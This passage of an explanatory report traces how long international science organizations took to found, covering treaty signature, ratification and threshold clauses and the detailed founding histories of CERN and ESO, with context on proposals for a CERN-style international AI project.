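# How long it takes to found an international science organization, from first proposal to operation

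## The steps from proposal to working organization, and how the time is counted

An international science organization is a research body that several governments found, pay for and govern together, usually by treaty. The best known is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Others are the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile; the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), based in Heidelberg; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; the European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron research facility in Lund, Sweden; and the Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO), which is building radio telescopes in South Africa and Australia. Governments share such projects mainly because none wants to pay the whole cost.

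Founding an international science organization takes years, but how many varies widely. CERN took under five years to go from first proposal to legal entity, and ITER took more than twenty. The subject has recently attracted new readers because several proposals for a joint international AI project use CERN as their model, and some forecasters expect transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within a few years.

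### From an idea to an agreed text

*Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), a policy paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes two ways that projects start. Some start with a small group of researchers who want to answer a basic question, and others start with governments that have aims besides knowledge. Either way, the scientists soon need a government mandate, meaning a decision by ministries to spend money on finding out whether the facility is feasible. This early conceptual phase is fragile, and the OECD urges funders to set aside resources for it.

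An interim body often does the work at this stage. It can be any temporary council, company or association that acts until the permanent organization exists. The preamble of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) refers to an earlier agreement that set up such a body, a council of government representatives, to plan the laboratory.

The design study then settles what the machine should do and roughly what it will cost. Once governments have a cost estimate to divide, they bargain over the site, the cost shares and the text of the founding agreement. These three issues are hard to separate because the host country gains jobs and contracts, and the others commonly expect it to pay more in return.

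The text has to answer many practical questions. CERN's convention, as its members had amended it by 1971, places the seat in Geneva and ties each state's contribution to its national income. Every member has one vote in the council. New members need the unanimous agreement of the existing ones, and no member may give notice of withdrawal until the convention has been in force for seven years. A finance or foreign ministry can delay agreement on any of these clauses.

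The legal rules for the steps that follow come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which expressly covers treaties that found international organizations. Under the Convention, a written agreement between states under international law is a treaty, whatever the parties call it. By default, every state that took part in drawing up the text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. The two-thirds rule is of limited use for founding a laboratory, because a government that is outvoted does not have to pay for it.

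### Signature, ratification and deposit

Governments sign the text after the negotiators have adopted it. By signing, a government confirms that the text is authentic and shows that it is willing to continue towards joining. Signing seldom creates the organization in law, although ministers usually attend the ceremony and the press may well report it as the organization's birth.

A United Nations handbook on final clauses (the closing articles of a treaty, which cover matters such as signature and entry into force) distinguishes simple from definitive signature. A simple signature announces that the state intends to take a further step later, and imposes none of the treaty's own obligations. A definitive signature binds the state to the treaty at once. Governments use definitive signature mostly in agreements between two states and rarely in modern treaties among many. If a treaty allows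 both and a government does not confirm in writing which it means, the UN Secretary-General assumes the signature is simple.

A simple signature still has some effect. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* adds that signature entitles the state to ratify. But a signatory to a laboratory's founding agreement does not yet owe the laboratory any money under it. The time between signature and ratification allows governments to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires.

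Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty. People also use the word for the vote in parliament, which is a domestic event. In international law, ratification normally counts from the date the government deposits a signed document, the instrument of ratification, with the depositary, which is the government or official that keeps the treaty. CERN's depositary is the director-general of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organization. If a parliament approves a treaty in March and the government deposits its instrument in September, the ratification dates from September. "Acceptance" and "approval" have the same legal effect as ratification. A state that did not sign the treaty can join in a single step, called accession.

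The domestic steps differ between countries. In the United Kingdom, the UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires a minister to lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, which takes about five weeks in term and longer over a recess. Parliament does not have to vote in favour. According to the UK Parliament's procedural guide *Scrutiny of international agreements*, the government can override an objection from the House of Lords by giving its reasons. If the House of Commons objects, a further 21 days begin once the government has given its reasons. The Commons could in principle block a treaty indefinitely by objecting repeatedly, but according to the Constitution Society's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* it has not used this power.

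Britain is a poor guide to other parliaments. *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties*, an article in the Westminster politics magazine The House, calls the country an international outlier for giving its legislature so little say. Many other constitutions require a vote in favour, often in the form of a law. The statutory period of twenty-one sitting days also doesn't predict how long a government will take. The Netherlands and the UK signed the SKAO convention on the same day, but the Dutch deposited their instrument in under five months and the British took twenty-one months, according to the list that the UK government keeps as depositary.

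The United States can join an international agreement by several routes. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, notes that US law uses the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does, to mean an agreement that the President ratifies after the Senate has consented by a two-thirds majority. The Senate may attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify. If the Senate wants to amend the text, the other countries have to agree, which can reopen a deal that took years to negotiate.

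Most American agreements avoid this procedure. By the estimates that Mulligan cites, more than 90 percent are executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without the Senate's two-thirds vote. They come in three forms:

- A congressional-executive agreement rests on an ordinary law that both houses of Congress pass, before or after the negotiation.
- An executive agreement pursuant to a treaty draws its authority from an earlier treaty that the Senate approved.
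- A sole executive agreement relies only on the President's own constitutional powers.

No court has defined which subjects must go to the Senate as treaties, so an administration has some freedom in choosing the route. That choice can take the two-thirds Senate vote out of a laboratory's timetable, but Congress still has to approve the funding.

### Threshold clauses and provisional application

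Entry into force is the day the treaty takes legal effect and the organization begins to exist. The Vienna Convention lets the negotiators set the conditions. If they set none, the treaty takes effect only when every negotiating state has consented, so the date depends on the slowest government. The United Nations handbook, from the early 2000s, notes that this default had never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because unanimity is so hard to reach.

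Negotiators therefore write a threshold clause, which sets how many states must ratify before the agreement takes effect, and sometimes which states must be among them and what share of the budget they must cover. The simplest clauses set only a number. The agreement that founded the International Vaccine Institute needed three instruments and took effect as soon as the third was deposited. CERN's stricter clause required ratification by seven states, including Switzerland as the host, that together accounted for at least 75 percent of contributions.

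A treaty that requires few ratifications gets the organization started early, perhaps without the members whose money it needs. Requiring ratification by the host and the main funders makes the budget safer, but any one of them can then hold up all the rest. The United Nations handbook accepts the case for requiring such states but notes that this normally delays entry into force. The extreme example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which 44 listed states must all ratify and which is still not in force. Many treaties add a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months after the last necessary ratification is deposited, so that governments can finish their domestic legislation.

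Even when a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications to enter into force, reaching that number can take a long time. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980.

States can avoid some of the wait through provisional application, which means applying a treaty, or part of it, before it is in force. Either the text provides for this or the negotiators agree to it separately. A single state can sometimes do the same while its own ratification is pending, as Spain did for fourteen months with the SKAO convention. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can easily leave the arrangement by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. This makes provisional application a weak basis for a ten-year construction budget, especially compared with a convention like CERN's, under which no member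 could give notice of withdrawal for the first seven years.

### Why the organization needs to exist in law

An organization with legal personality can hold rights and duties in its own name, which lets it employ staff, sign contracts, own land and equipment, and go to court. Without it, another party, such as a university, a national laboratory or one of the governments, has to do these things and carries the risk if the project fails. CERN's convention gives the organization legal personality in its member states and makes the director-general its legal representative. The convention also forbids staff to take instructions from any government, a rule that would be hard to keep if a national ministry employed them.

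A planning council without legal personality can discuss a site but cannot easily order equipment such as magnets, so some projects set up an interim body with its own legal status. The OECD reports that the Square Kilometre Array partners needed such a body before construction to bind themselves to decisions on the project's site, headquarters and scope. They also used it to prepare the permanent organization.

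A treaty organization is only one possible legal form. In its comparison of legal structures, the OECD describes full international organizations as stable and resilient over the long term, but with a "very long birthing process". Looser international agreements are more flexible but involve lighter commitments. Non-profit companies under an intergovernmental agreement are stable but vulnerable to problems affecting their main members. The comparison draws on surveys that the OECD designed to illustrate the experiences of managers and funders, not to be statistically representative, so it doesn't estimate the length of the delay.

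### Five milestones

Construction may begin before entry into force or years after it, and design work often continues throughout, so the steps overlap. Five dates can still be found, or at least argued about, in nearly every case.

| Milestone | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | The first public or minuted call for the specific organization | Private talk, or a general wish for more cooperation |
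| First intergovernmental commitment | The first joint act by which governments give a mandate or money | One minister's speech of support |
| Signature | Governments sign the founding agreement | Initialling a draft |
| Entry into force, or other legal creation | The treaty takes effect, or the organization gains legal existence in another way | A vote in one parliament |
| First operation | The first use of the facility for its scientific purpose | An inauguration, or the end of building work |

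A lead time is the time between two of these milestones, and it means little unless both are named. In an invented example, two oceanographers discuss an ocean laboratory in letters in 2001, and one of them proposes it at a conference in 2004. Ministers pay for a design study in 2007. Governments sign the founding agreement in 2010, and it enters into force in 2012. A head of state opens the building in 2016, and the first experiment runs in 2018.

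The laboratory took eight years from first proposal to entry into force. The count is eleven years if it starts from the letters and five if it starts from the ministers' decision. First operation came fourteen years after the first proposal, or twelve if the opening ceremony counts as operation. Using correct dates, an advocate of the laboratory could therefore call it a five-year project, while a critic could count seventeen years, from the letters to first operation.

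### What kinds of evidence there are

Documentary histories, built from minutes, treaties and letters, can show what delayed a particular organization and for how long. Comparing cases can show which delays recur, but six organizations are too few to separate the causes, and all six survived, so the comparison leaves out proposals that failed. Statistical studies and theories of treaty-making can show how the number of states or the design of a treaty affects delay across hundreds of agreements, though few of those agreements created a laboratory. Recent AI bodies can show how fast governments now act on AI, though mostly with lighter commitments than a founding treaty. Forecasts of AI progress can suggest how much time a new organization might have, but they are judgments, and many disagree.

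## CERN: under five years from proposal to legal entity

CERN was first proposed on 9 December 1949, and its convention entered into force four years and nine months later, on 29 September 1954. Most of what follows comes from *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) by Lew Kowarski, a physicist who helped to prepare the first proposal and later led the planning of the site and buildings. He was therefore hardly neutral about why the project went well, but the chronology rests mainly on CERN's two founding treaties, which he printed in full, and the dates he gave for each government's ratification.

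| Milestone | Date | Time since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 9 December 1949 | |
| First intergovernmental commitment (the interim agreement) | 15 February 1952 | 2 years 2 months |
| Signature of the convention | 1 July 1953 | 3 years 6 months |
| Entry into force | 29 September 1954 | 4 years 9 months |
| First operation, smaller accelerator | 1957 | 7 to 8 years |
| First operation, larger accelerator | November 1959 | almost 10 years |

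### From a general idea to a planning council

*Cern's Early History Revisited* (Khan, 2005) traces private talk about a shared laboratory to a trip that the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi made to Massachusetts in July 1946. The first public call came several years later at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne, where Raoul Dautry, the head of France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie. De Broglie proposed a laboratory that would stand outside and above the participating nations and have more money than any national laboratory. He cited the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, as a precedent. Dautry's own speech and the conference's resolution mentioned nuclear physics, but de Broglie's message did not.

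Six months later, on 7 June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi made a similar proposal to UNESCO's General Conference in Florence. The conference authorized UNESCO's director-general to help countries set up regional research centres. The resolution named no field of research, though *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (The New York Times, 1950) reported that Rabi had asked for a nuclear physics laboratory with a cyclotron. *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (Krige, 2004) traces CERN's birth to this meeting. December 1949 is the better starting point, because the Lausanne conference had already linked a European laboratory with nuclear physics, and the people behind it stayed with the project. Counting from Florence would shorten the total to four years and three months.

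The Florence resolution gave UNESCO a mandate but no budget for a detailed study. The first money came in December 1950, around the time of a meeting in Geneva, when Italy, followed by France and Belgium, pledged a total of about $10,000. Participants at the meeting also said explicitly, for the first time, that the laboratory should have a large particle accelerator, which drives particles to high energies so that physicists can study their collisions.

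Pierre Auger, the French physicist who ran UNESCO's science department, then chose consultants who served in a personal capacity and reported only to him. This was unusual, because governments planning a joint scientific body normally appointed official experts to negotiate for them from the start. The consultants came from eight countries and first met in May 1951. They proposed a very ambitious accelerator, second to none in the world, and a smaller conventional one that would let experiments start early. They also advised the governments to begin with a temporary planning body, which they expected to need twelve to eighteen months and at most $250,000.

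Serious opposition appeared that summer. *History of CERN, I* (Hermann, Belloni and colleagues, 1987), written by CERN's own historians, calls the months up to August 1951 a time of "informed optimism" and the months from August to December a "period of conflict". *Cool heads in the cold war* (Petitjean, 2006) reports that the British thought themselves ahead of the rest of Europe in particle physics and wanted only a modest annex to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. One British physicist called the larger plan one of the "high-flown and crazy ideas which emanate from UNESCO". Bohr also doubted that building a laboratory from scratch was practical. The planners compromised by keeping the new accelerators in the plan and basing the theoretical work in Copenhagen for the first years.

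Governments became formally involved only in December 1951, at a conference in Paris, seven months after the consultants began discussing aims and methods. UNESCO had invited all its European members, but the Eastern European ones did not reply. A second meeting, in Geneva, produced the interim agreement of 15 February 1952. The signature pages show that nine states signed it that day and that Belgium and Norway followed in April and May, although summaries usually say that all eleven signed on 15 February.

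The interim agreement created the provisional Council, an interim body with legal personality in its members' territory. Its main task was to plan the laboratory and draft a convention for it. The agreement would run for eighteen months, or until the convention took effect if that came sooner. Governments had designed it to start quickly:

- Its threshold clause asked for only five states and contributions worth $100,000.
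- A state could join by definitive signature, with no ratification to follow. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia all did so on the first day.
- A state that had signed and promised a contribution could take a full part in the Council before it ratified. Greece ratified only in January 1954, and the list of deposits has no entry for Italy at all, although the Council's secretary-general was Amaldi.

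France deposited its instrument on 11 April and Sweden on 2 May, bringing the total to five states in eleven weeks. Kowarski attributes this speed to the small amount of money involved. West Germany had promised $35,000 and Norway no more than $5,000, while Denmark had offered the use of Bohr's institute. Britain did not sign, but it attended as an observer and gave money.

### Site, cost shares and text

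The Council first met on 5 May 1952. It set up four planning groups: one for each of the two accelerators, one for theory under Bohr, and one under Kowarski for the site, buildings and administration. The senior staff worked part-time and lived in seven countries.

Choosing the site took five months. The candidates were Copenhagen, Geneva, Arnhem and Longjumeau (near Paris). Kowarski's group sent the local authorities a uniform questionnaire and compared the answers. The Council picked Geneva at its session in Amsterdam in early October. Some people in Geneva objected, and a bill to prohibit the laboratory went to a cantonal referendum in June 1953. The local authorities campaigned for the laboratory, and according to Kowarski, over 70 percent voted in CERN's favour. *European Physics Laboratory* (Physics Today, 1953) reported the bill's defeat and the signing of the convention, which followed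 within weeks.

In January 1953, the negotiations turned mainly to the text of the convention and each state's share of the cost. By then Amaldi had visited London, and Sir Ben Lockspeiser, head of the British government's scientific research department, took a leading part in the negotiations. The planners estimated the cost for seven years at 130 million Swiss francs, a figure the Council noted but did not formally approve. The drafters worked on the text in Paris through the last week of June, and nine states, including Britain, signed on 1 July. Switzerland signed on 17 July, Denmark on 23 December and Norway on 31 December, the last day for signing.

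The convention described the larger machine only as a proton synchrotron "for energies above ten gigaelectronvolts". In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, had invented a better way to focus the beam, and CERN's designers were by now planning for 20 to 30 gigaelectronvolts. Because the convention set only a minimum energy, governments did not have to amend it when the design later changed.

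### The threshold clause

To take effect, the convention needed ratification under Article XVIII by seven states, including Switzerland, that together covered at least 75 percent of contributions. Kowarski's annexes list each state's share and the date it deposited its ratification, which show which condition caused the delay.

| State | Instrument deposited | Share of contributions (%) | Running total (%) |
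|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 30 December 1953 | 23.84 | 23.84 |
| Switzerland | 12 February 1954 | 3.71 | 27.55 |
| Denmark | 5 April 1954 | 2.48 | 30.03 |
| Netherlands | 15 June 1954 | 3.68 | 33.71 |
| Greece | 7 July 1954 | 0.97 | 34.68 |
| Sweden | 15 July 1954 | 4.98 | 39.66 |
| Belgium | 19 July 1954 | 4.88 | 44.54 |
| France | 29 September 1954 | 23.84 | 68.38 |
| West Germany | 29 September 1954 | 17.70 | 86.08 |
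| Norway | 4 October 1954 | 1.79 | 87.87 |
| Yugoslavia | 9 February 1955 | 1.93 | 89.80 |
| Italy | 24 February 1955 | 10.20 | 100.00 |

Switzerland ratified the convention in February 1954, and Belgium became the seventh state to do so on 19 July. CERN would have come into existence that day, with less than half of its budget secured, without the rule that ratifying states had to cover 75 percent of the budget. The rule delayed it by another ten weeks, until France and West Germany both deposited their ratifications at UNESCO's headquarters on 29 September. Neither ratification would have been enough alone.

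The scale of contributions gave France and Britain, the two largest contributors, a near-veto. If either had stayed out, every other state except Greece would have had to ratify. Waiting for ratifications meant that CERN began with 86 percent of its contributions secured.

The convention allowed states that had not yet ratified it to attend the Council until the end of 1954, and to vote if they had paid. A state that joined after that date had to make a special contribution towards what the others had already spent on construction. Yugoslavia and Italy missed the deadline by a few weeks.

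### Fifteen months of building before ratification

Until its convention entered into force, CERN had only the legal powers of a planning body. Governments had extended the interim agreement on 30 June 1953, the day before they signed the convention. Under that agreement the Council was only supposed to supervise design groups scattered around Europe, but in practice it began to build a laboratory.

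The provisional CERN began signing design contracts with an architect in July 1953. In October, before any state had ratified the convention, the team for the larger accelerator moved to Geneva, where it worked in the university's physics institute and in temporary huts beside it. An administrative office opened the same month and later moved to a villa at the airport. Workshops, a library and a printing shop followed in the summer of 1954. The team for the smaller accelerator stayed in Amsterdam and got its specifications and tenders ready so that contracts could go out as soon as anyone had the power to sign them.

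Excavation started at Meyrin, outside Geneva, on 17 May 1954. By then only Britain, Switzerland and Denmark had ratified, and together they accounted for 30 percent of contributions. By the end of September CERN had about 120 staff, nearly half of them working on the larger accelerator, and occupied about 2,500 square metres.

In October 1953, before the organization existed, the Council tried to choose its director. Kowarski recalls in a later memoir, *CERN's First Director-General, 1954-1955*, that the Council almost unanimously favoured Cornelis Bakker, who led the smaller accelerator's team. West Germany, represented by Werner Heisenberg, objected, and the Council dropped the matter because it wanted unanimity. Bohr and Heisenberg's candidate, the Swiss-American physicist Felix Bloch, took the post in October 1954. He left within a year, and Bakker succeeded him.

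The interim agreement had not provided money for all this. The original endowment of about 1 million Swiss francs lasted until late 1953, after which the Council asked governments for more money at each session. Spending from May 1952 to September 1954 came to about 3.7 million francs, more than three times the consultants' upper estimate. Their forecast for the planning was sound, since the convention was ready after fourteen months. Most of the extra money paid for work done while the parliaments deliberated.

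Kowarski writes that the work done before ratification would have been a "waste of money and effort" if ratification had failed, and an "unprecedented gain of time" if it succeeded. He adds that the people in charge would hardly have accepted that they were gambling. Governments risked 3.7 million francs, less than 3 percent of the 130 million they expected to spend over seven years. If ratification had failed, they would still have had the plans and drawings, to which every member was entitled. The engineers and scientists risked more, because they had left secure jobs for Geneva on what Kowarski calls a mere "moral commitment".

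The provisional Council ceased to exist when the convention took effect. For the next eight days, Amaldi was the sole owner of everything CERN had, until the permanent Council held its first session on 7 and 8 October 1954.

### First operation, and some wrong totals

The smaller accelerator, a synchrocyclotron, went into service in 1957, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS's *Le CERN, au coeur de la matière*, about three years after the convention entered into force. The proton synchrotron, the ambitious machine the consultants had asked for in 1951, followed in November 1959. Some chronologies instead use the date of its inauguration, 5 February 1960.

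Several summaries make the founding look shorter or simpler than it was. In a blog post about how Europe could create a "CERN for AI", Seifert counts "almost 4.5 years" from de Broglie's message to complete ratification. The convention took effect after four years and nine months, and ratification was complete only after five years and two months, when Italy deposited its instrument. JURIST (2009), a legal news site, says twelve nations signed the convention on 29 September 1954, the day it took effect, which leaves no time for ratification. Petitjean gives a reasonable total of five years but dates the signing to June 1954, which makes ratification appear to have taken three months. CERN's online timeline says all twelve states signed at the Paris session, but three of them signed later.

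These delays matter to anyone using CERN as a model. Ratification took fifteen months, about a quarter of the total time, even though the governments broadly agreed and the sums were modest.

### Why it was quick

Kowarski's account ends with three reasons for CERN's success. They explain why CERN could begin its legal existence with so much work already done, though people often cite them to explain how quickly it was founded. He calls this a head start of "several years", which is generous, because the provisional Council had existed for two years and five months and had been building for only fifteen months of that.

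He first credits ambitious and sharply defined aims, present "from the very beginning". He thought a huge machine excites people more than the general good of physics does. The dates support this only from December 1950, since neither de Broglie's message nor the Florence resolution stated the laboratory's purpose. The project's size was also one reason for the quarrel with the British in late 1951, and Petitjean notes that they complained of its scientific vagueness too. But once the consultants had named two machines, the governments had a definite project to cost and divide.

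Kowarski's next reason is that scientists helped plan the organization throughout, rather than just filling in a framework designed by officials. Later historians largely agree. Pestre (1984), in *L'organisation européenne pour la recherche nucléaire (CERN)*, credits "scientific administrators" and physicists whose commitment to Europe outweighed the political differences between their countries. Petitjean stresses Auger's personal networks. Auger's method probably saved time because the experts could argue about the design before any government had an official position to defend. But Lockspeiser and other national officials were also closely involved in working out the convention and the cost shares in the first half of 1953.

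The last of the three is that a big project starts slowly, so it can begin with a small budget and a modest legal arrangement while governments build the full legal structure. This has the best support in the record. The interim agreement took eleven weeks to enter into force and the convention fifteen months. The interim agreement did little to speed up ratification, but less of the waiting time was lost. It also gave Britain more than a year to watch the project from inside before it had to commit.

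All three reasons concern what the founders did, and Kowarski says less about their luck. Pestre's summary adds that no European country could afford such a laboratory alone, so no strong national project competed with the joint one. Krige adds the role of the United States. Rabi spoke in Florence with the State Department's authorization, less than a year after the first Soviet atomic test had made American secrecy seem less worthwhile. Europeans took the speech as a sign that the United States would not obstruct them. The Americans also wanted West Germany included, in line with the Marshall Plan, their programme for rebuilding Europe.

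Rabi insisted that the laboratory have no nuclear reactor. Reactors involved atomic power and military secrets, and he expected governments with a stake in one to put national interests and their private dealings with Washington first. Krige (2005) adds that a reactor, which the French were promoting, would have kept West Germany out. High-energy physics had no obvious military or commercial use, so governments had less to protect. This seems at least as important as anything on Kowarski's list.

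How much credit Rabi deserves is a separate dispute. In *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, argues that the Florence speech essentially summarized what European physicists and politicians had already proposed, and quotes Rabi as saying that he "bowed out" afterwards. Krige replies that he had not meant to assign credit. The two views are compatible, since American approval removed an obstacle while Europeans did the work and paid for it. Rabi asked the Marshall Plan's Paris office for funds, without success.

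ESO and EMBL later followed CERN's model and took more than ten years each, so the treaty's legal form cannot explain CERN's speed. Post-war enthusiasm for European unity helps explain why the idea attracted interest, but it does little to explain which countries ratified promptly. Britain had missed the early meetings, opposed the plan and declined to sign the interim agreement, yet it was the first to ratify the convention. Italy, which had pledged the first money in 1950, ratified last, nearly fourteen months after Britain.

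## ESO and EMBL: more than ten years each on the CERN model

ESO took ten years and six months from first proposal to entry into force, and EMBL took ten years and nine months. Both had CERN's convention as a model, and ratification took fourteen or fifteen months, about as long as CERN's. Nearly all the additional time compared with CERN came before signature. CERN's governments signed three and a half years after the first proposal, while ESO's and EMBL's took more than nine.

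| Milestone | ESO | Time since first proposal | EMBL | Time since first proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 21 June 1953 | | 16 September 1963 | |
| First intergovernmental commitment | 5 October 1962 (the signature itself) | 9 years 3 months | 28 June 1972 (approval of the project) | 8 years 9 months |
| Signature | 5 October 1962 | 9 years 3 months | 10 May 1973 | 9 years 7 months |
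| Entry into force | 17 January 1964 | 10 years 6 months | 4 July 1974 | 10 years 9 months |
| First operation | End of 1966 | About 13 and a half years | 1974 | About 11 years |

### ESO: seven years without a government treaty

In the spring of 1953, Walter Baade, an astronomer at the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories in California, spent two months in Leiden as the guest of the Dutch astronomer Jan Oort. Together they came up with the idea of a joint European observatory in the southern hemisphere. All the world's largest telescopes were in the north, where the centre of our galaxy and the nearest galaxies are hard or impossible to observe.

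The main account of what followed is *ESO's Early History* (Blaauw, 1991). Adriaan Blaauw worked at Leiden in 1953, became secretary in 1959 of the committee that planned ESO, and directed the organization from 1970 to 1974. He sympathizes with the astronomers against the ministries, but he quotes their minutes and letters at length, so readers can often check his judgements.

Oort gathered a small group in Leiden on 21 June 1953. According to the minutes, Baade proposed a reflecting telescope with a mirror about 3 metres across, like the one at Lick Observatory in California, and a Schmidt telescope (which photographs wide areas of sky) like the one at Palomar. Engineers had already solved the problems of both designs, so copying them would save time. The group estimated the cost at $2.5 million to build and $100,000 a year to run. Jan Bannier, the head of the Dutch research council, was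 present, and according to Blaauw he was also president of CERN's council at the time.

On 26 January 1954, again in Leiden, twelve astronomers from Belgium, Britain, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a statement asking their national scientific organizations to recommend the project to the authorities. They kept the group small because inviting every member of the International Astronomical Union would have caused great complications. They wrote that the participation of all six countries seemed indispensable, and they expected to build the observatory over the next ten years.

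The astronomers at first hoped for an agreement between learned societies rather than one between governments. Bannier and Gösta Funke, a Swedish research official who also sat on CERN's council, drafted such an agreement for a meeting in November 1954. The draft made little progress for more than five years. The ESO committee had no permanent president or secretary until October 1957, and national research councils paid for its work one year at a time.

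Most of that work was testing sites in South Africa, and the cost of the tests forced the committee to consider a treaty. The committee's budget for 1959 and the first half of 1960 was $32,346. For the following year and a half it needed $363,000, which was more than research councils could promise from year to year. In July 1960 Bannier presented a new draft, largely adapted from CERN's convention. It was still formally an agreement between organizations, but he told the committee that governments would have to conclude it.

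ESO's founders therefore turned to CERN's convention as a model seven years after the first proposal. Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office later printed the final ESO text as *Convention establishing a European Organization for Astronomical Research in the Southern Hemisphere* (2003). Its article on contributions refers to the rule in CERN's convention for calculating each state's share from its national income.

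### Britain's withdrawal

British astronomers attended the committee's meetings until April 1957 and then stopped coming for several years. They had become more interested in building a telescope in Australia with other Commonwealth countries. In July 1960 Richard Woolley, the Astronomer Royal, told Oort that Britain preferred the Commonwealth telescope and would support a European one only as a second choice, and only if each country received observing time and votes in proportion to what it paid. ESO's draft convention gave every member one vote, as CERN's did.

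The two sides never negotiated over these terms. British representatives attended three more meetings in 1961 and none after that. Britain had also been sceptical about CERN, but in that case it had no comparable partnership to turn to. It joined ESO on 24 June 2002, forty-nine years after the Leiden meeting.

### The Ford Foundation's million dollars

Britain's departure left five countries to share the rising cost of building the observatory, which was estimated at $5 million by 1959. Oort had asked the Ford Foundation, an American charity that funded projects worldwide, for help in August 1956, but it refused. He and the Swedish astronomer Bertil Lindblad tried again in October 1958 and got little encouragement. A year later the foundation's trustees set aside $1 million, on two administrative conditions and a third that at least four of the five countries sign the convention.

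The grant equalled the average share of the five countries, so the observatory could survive the loss of one of them. It probably had its greatest effect in Paris. Frank Edmondson, an American astronomer, describes what happened there in an annex to Blaauw's book, drawing on the foundation's archives. Shepard Stone, the foundation's director of international programmes, travelled to Paris three weeks after the trustees' decision and spoke to Jean Monnet, who was close to the finance minister, Antoine Pinay. A friend of Stone's who ran French higher education wrote a memorandum to Pinay in French for Stone to sign, and Monnet delivered it himself.

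On 6 November 1959 André Danjon, the director of the Paris Observatory, wrote to Oort that things were moving at last. The French government announced on 28 June 1960 that it would take part.

Edmondson calls the promised grant the "catalytic agent" and thinks that ESO might otherwise have remained a dream. The phrase comes from the foundation staff's own recommendation of the grant, so it began as a prediction. The timing still supports the claim, since the French file had hardly moved for two years and then moved within weeks. Oort, in letters, and the German astronomer Otto Heckmann, in a later account, also credit the grant with helping in other capitals. But it did little to shorten the next stage. Governments took another two years and three months to sign, and the foundation paid only in September 1964, after the convention had taken effect. ESO spent the money on the quartz blank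 for its main telescope's mirror.

### What the "final struggles" were about

Blaauw calls the years from 1957 to 1962 "The Final Struggles". The struggle was mostly to get the French government to agree to take part and pay. The wording of the convention became an issue only towards the end.

By the middle of 1957 French approval looked very unlikely. Danjon expected the finance ministry to oppose the project and could not even get money for the site tests. That October the committee drew up one budget with France and one without. Some members considered a German financial guarantee to keep the project going, but they never obtained one. In the autumn of 1958 the French astronomers asked to be excused from a meeting because their country seemed unable to help pay for the tests.

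French cabinets were short-lived and occupied with the war in Algeria. Danjon's letters to Oort show how this affected ESO, a minor matter for the government. In December 1959 an official at the education ministry had everything ready for the cabinet to consider ESO. The education minister resigned around Christmas, the finance minister also left, and an uprising in Algiers followed. Danjon then had to explain the project from the beginning to the new education minister's staff. Oort wrote on 1 March 1960 that worry had kept him awake for half the night. Danjon replied that anyone who came near the government could see that it was obsessed with North Africa, not South Africa. Some months later he counted four ministries whose agreement he needed, three of which had changed ministers since January.

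France was hesitating over about $170,000 a year. In December 1959 Danjon told his government that, with the Ford grant, the five countries would have to find $4 million over eight years, and that France would pay a third of it. ESO still had to go through all four ministries, and such a small sum probably gave none of them much reason to hurry.

The wording became the main obstacle only after the decision of June 1960. The partners had agreed that France would invite them to the signing and that the French text would be the basic one, so they depended on French officials to prepare it. Discussion of that text began around the end of 1960, and the negotiators then had trouble agreeing on a German version. In late 1961, when everyone believed the text was settled, French and German officials disagreed over how to interpret the clause on sharing contributions. Heckmann had resolved this by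 the end of March 1962, and the ambassadors signed in Paris on 5 October.

### ESO's threshold clause

Article XIV of the convention required four ratifications from states that together paid at least 70 percent of contributions. The dates of deposit in the table come from Omnilex's *Convention portant création d’une Organisation européenne pour des recherches astronomiques*, a copy of the Swiss federal treaty record. The contribution shares come from the convention's annex.

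| State | Instrument deposited | Share of contributions (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 12 June 1963 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| Sweden | 4 November 1963 | 11.53 | 22.02 |
| West Germany | 5 December 1963 | 33.33 | 55.35 |
| France | 17 January 1964 | 33.33 | 88.68 |
| Belgium | 2 October 1967 | 11.32 | 100.00 |

Blaauw gives earlier dates for the Netherlands (21 March 1963) and West Germany (10 November 1963). They may refer to approval at home.

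The convention limited every member to a third of the budget, so that none could dominate. France and West Germany each paid that maximum, and either could still block the convention alone, because the other four states would have reached only 66.67 percent of the required 70. The 70 percent condition caused no delay, because France was also the fourth state to ratify.

ESO's starting date may have depended more on France's schedule for ratifying treaties than on astronomy. France ratified ESO's convention on 17 January 1964, the same day it ratified that of the European Space Research Organisation, according to UK Parliament's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Space Research Organisation*. It had signed the space convention four months before ESO's.

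Belgium deposited its instrument of ratification almost five years after signing. By then Denmark, which was not one of the original five signatories, had been a member for more than a month. The threshold clause allowed ESO to go ahead without Belgium, but with a budget 11 percent smaller than full membership would have provided.

### The move to Chile and the first telescope

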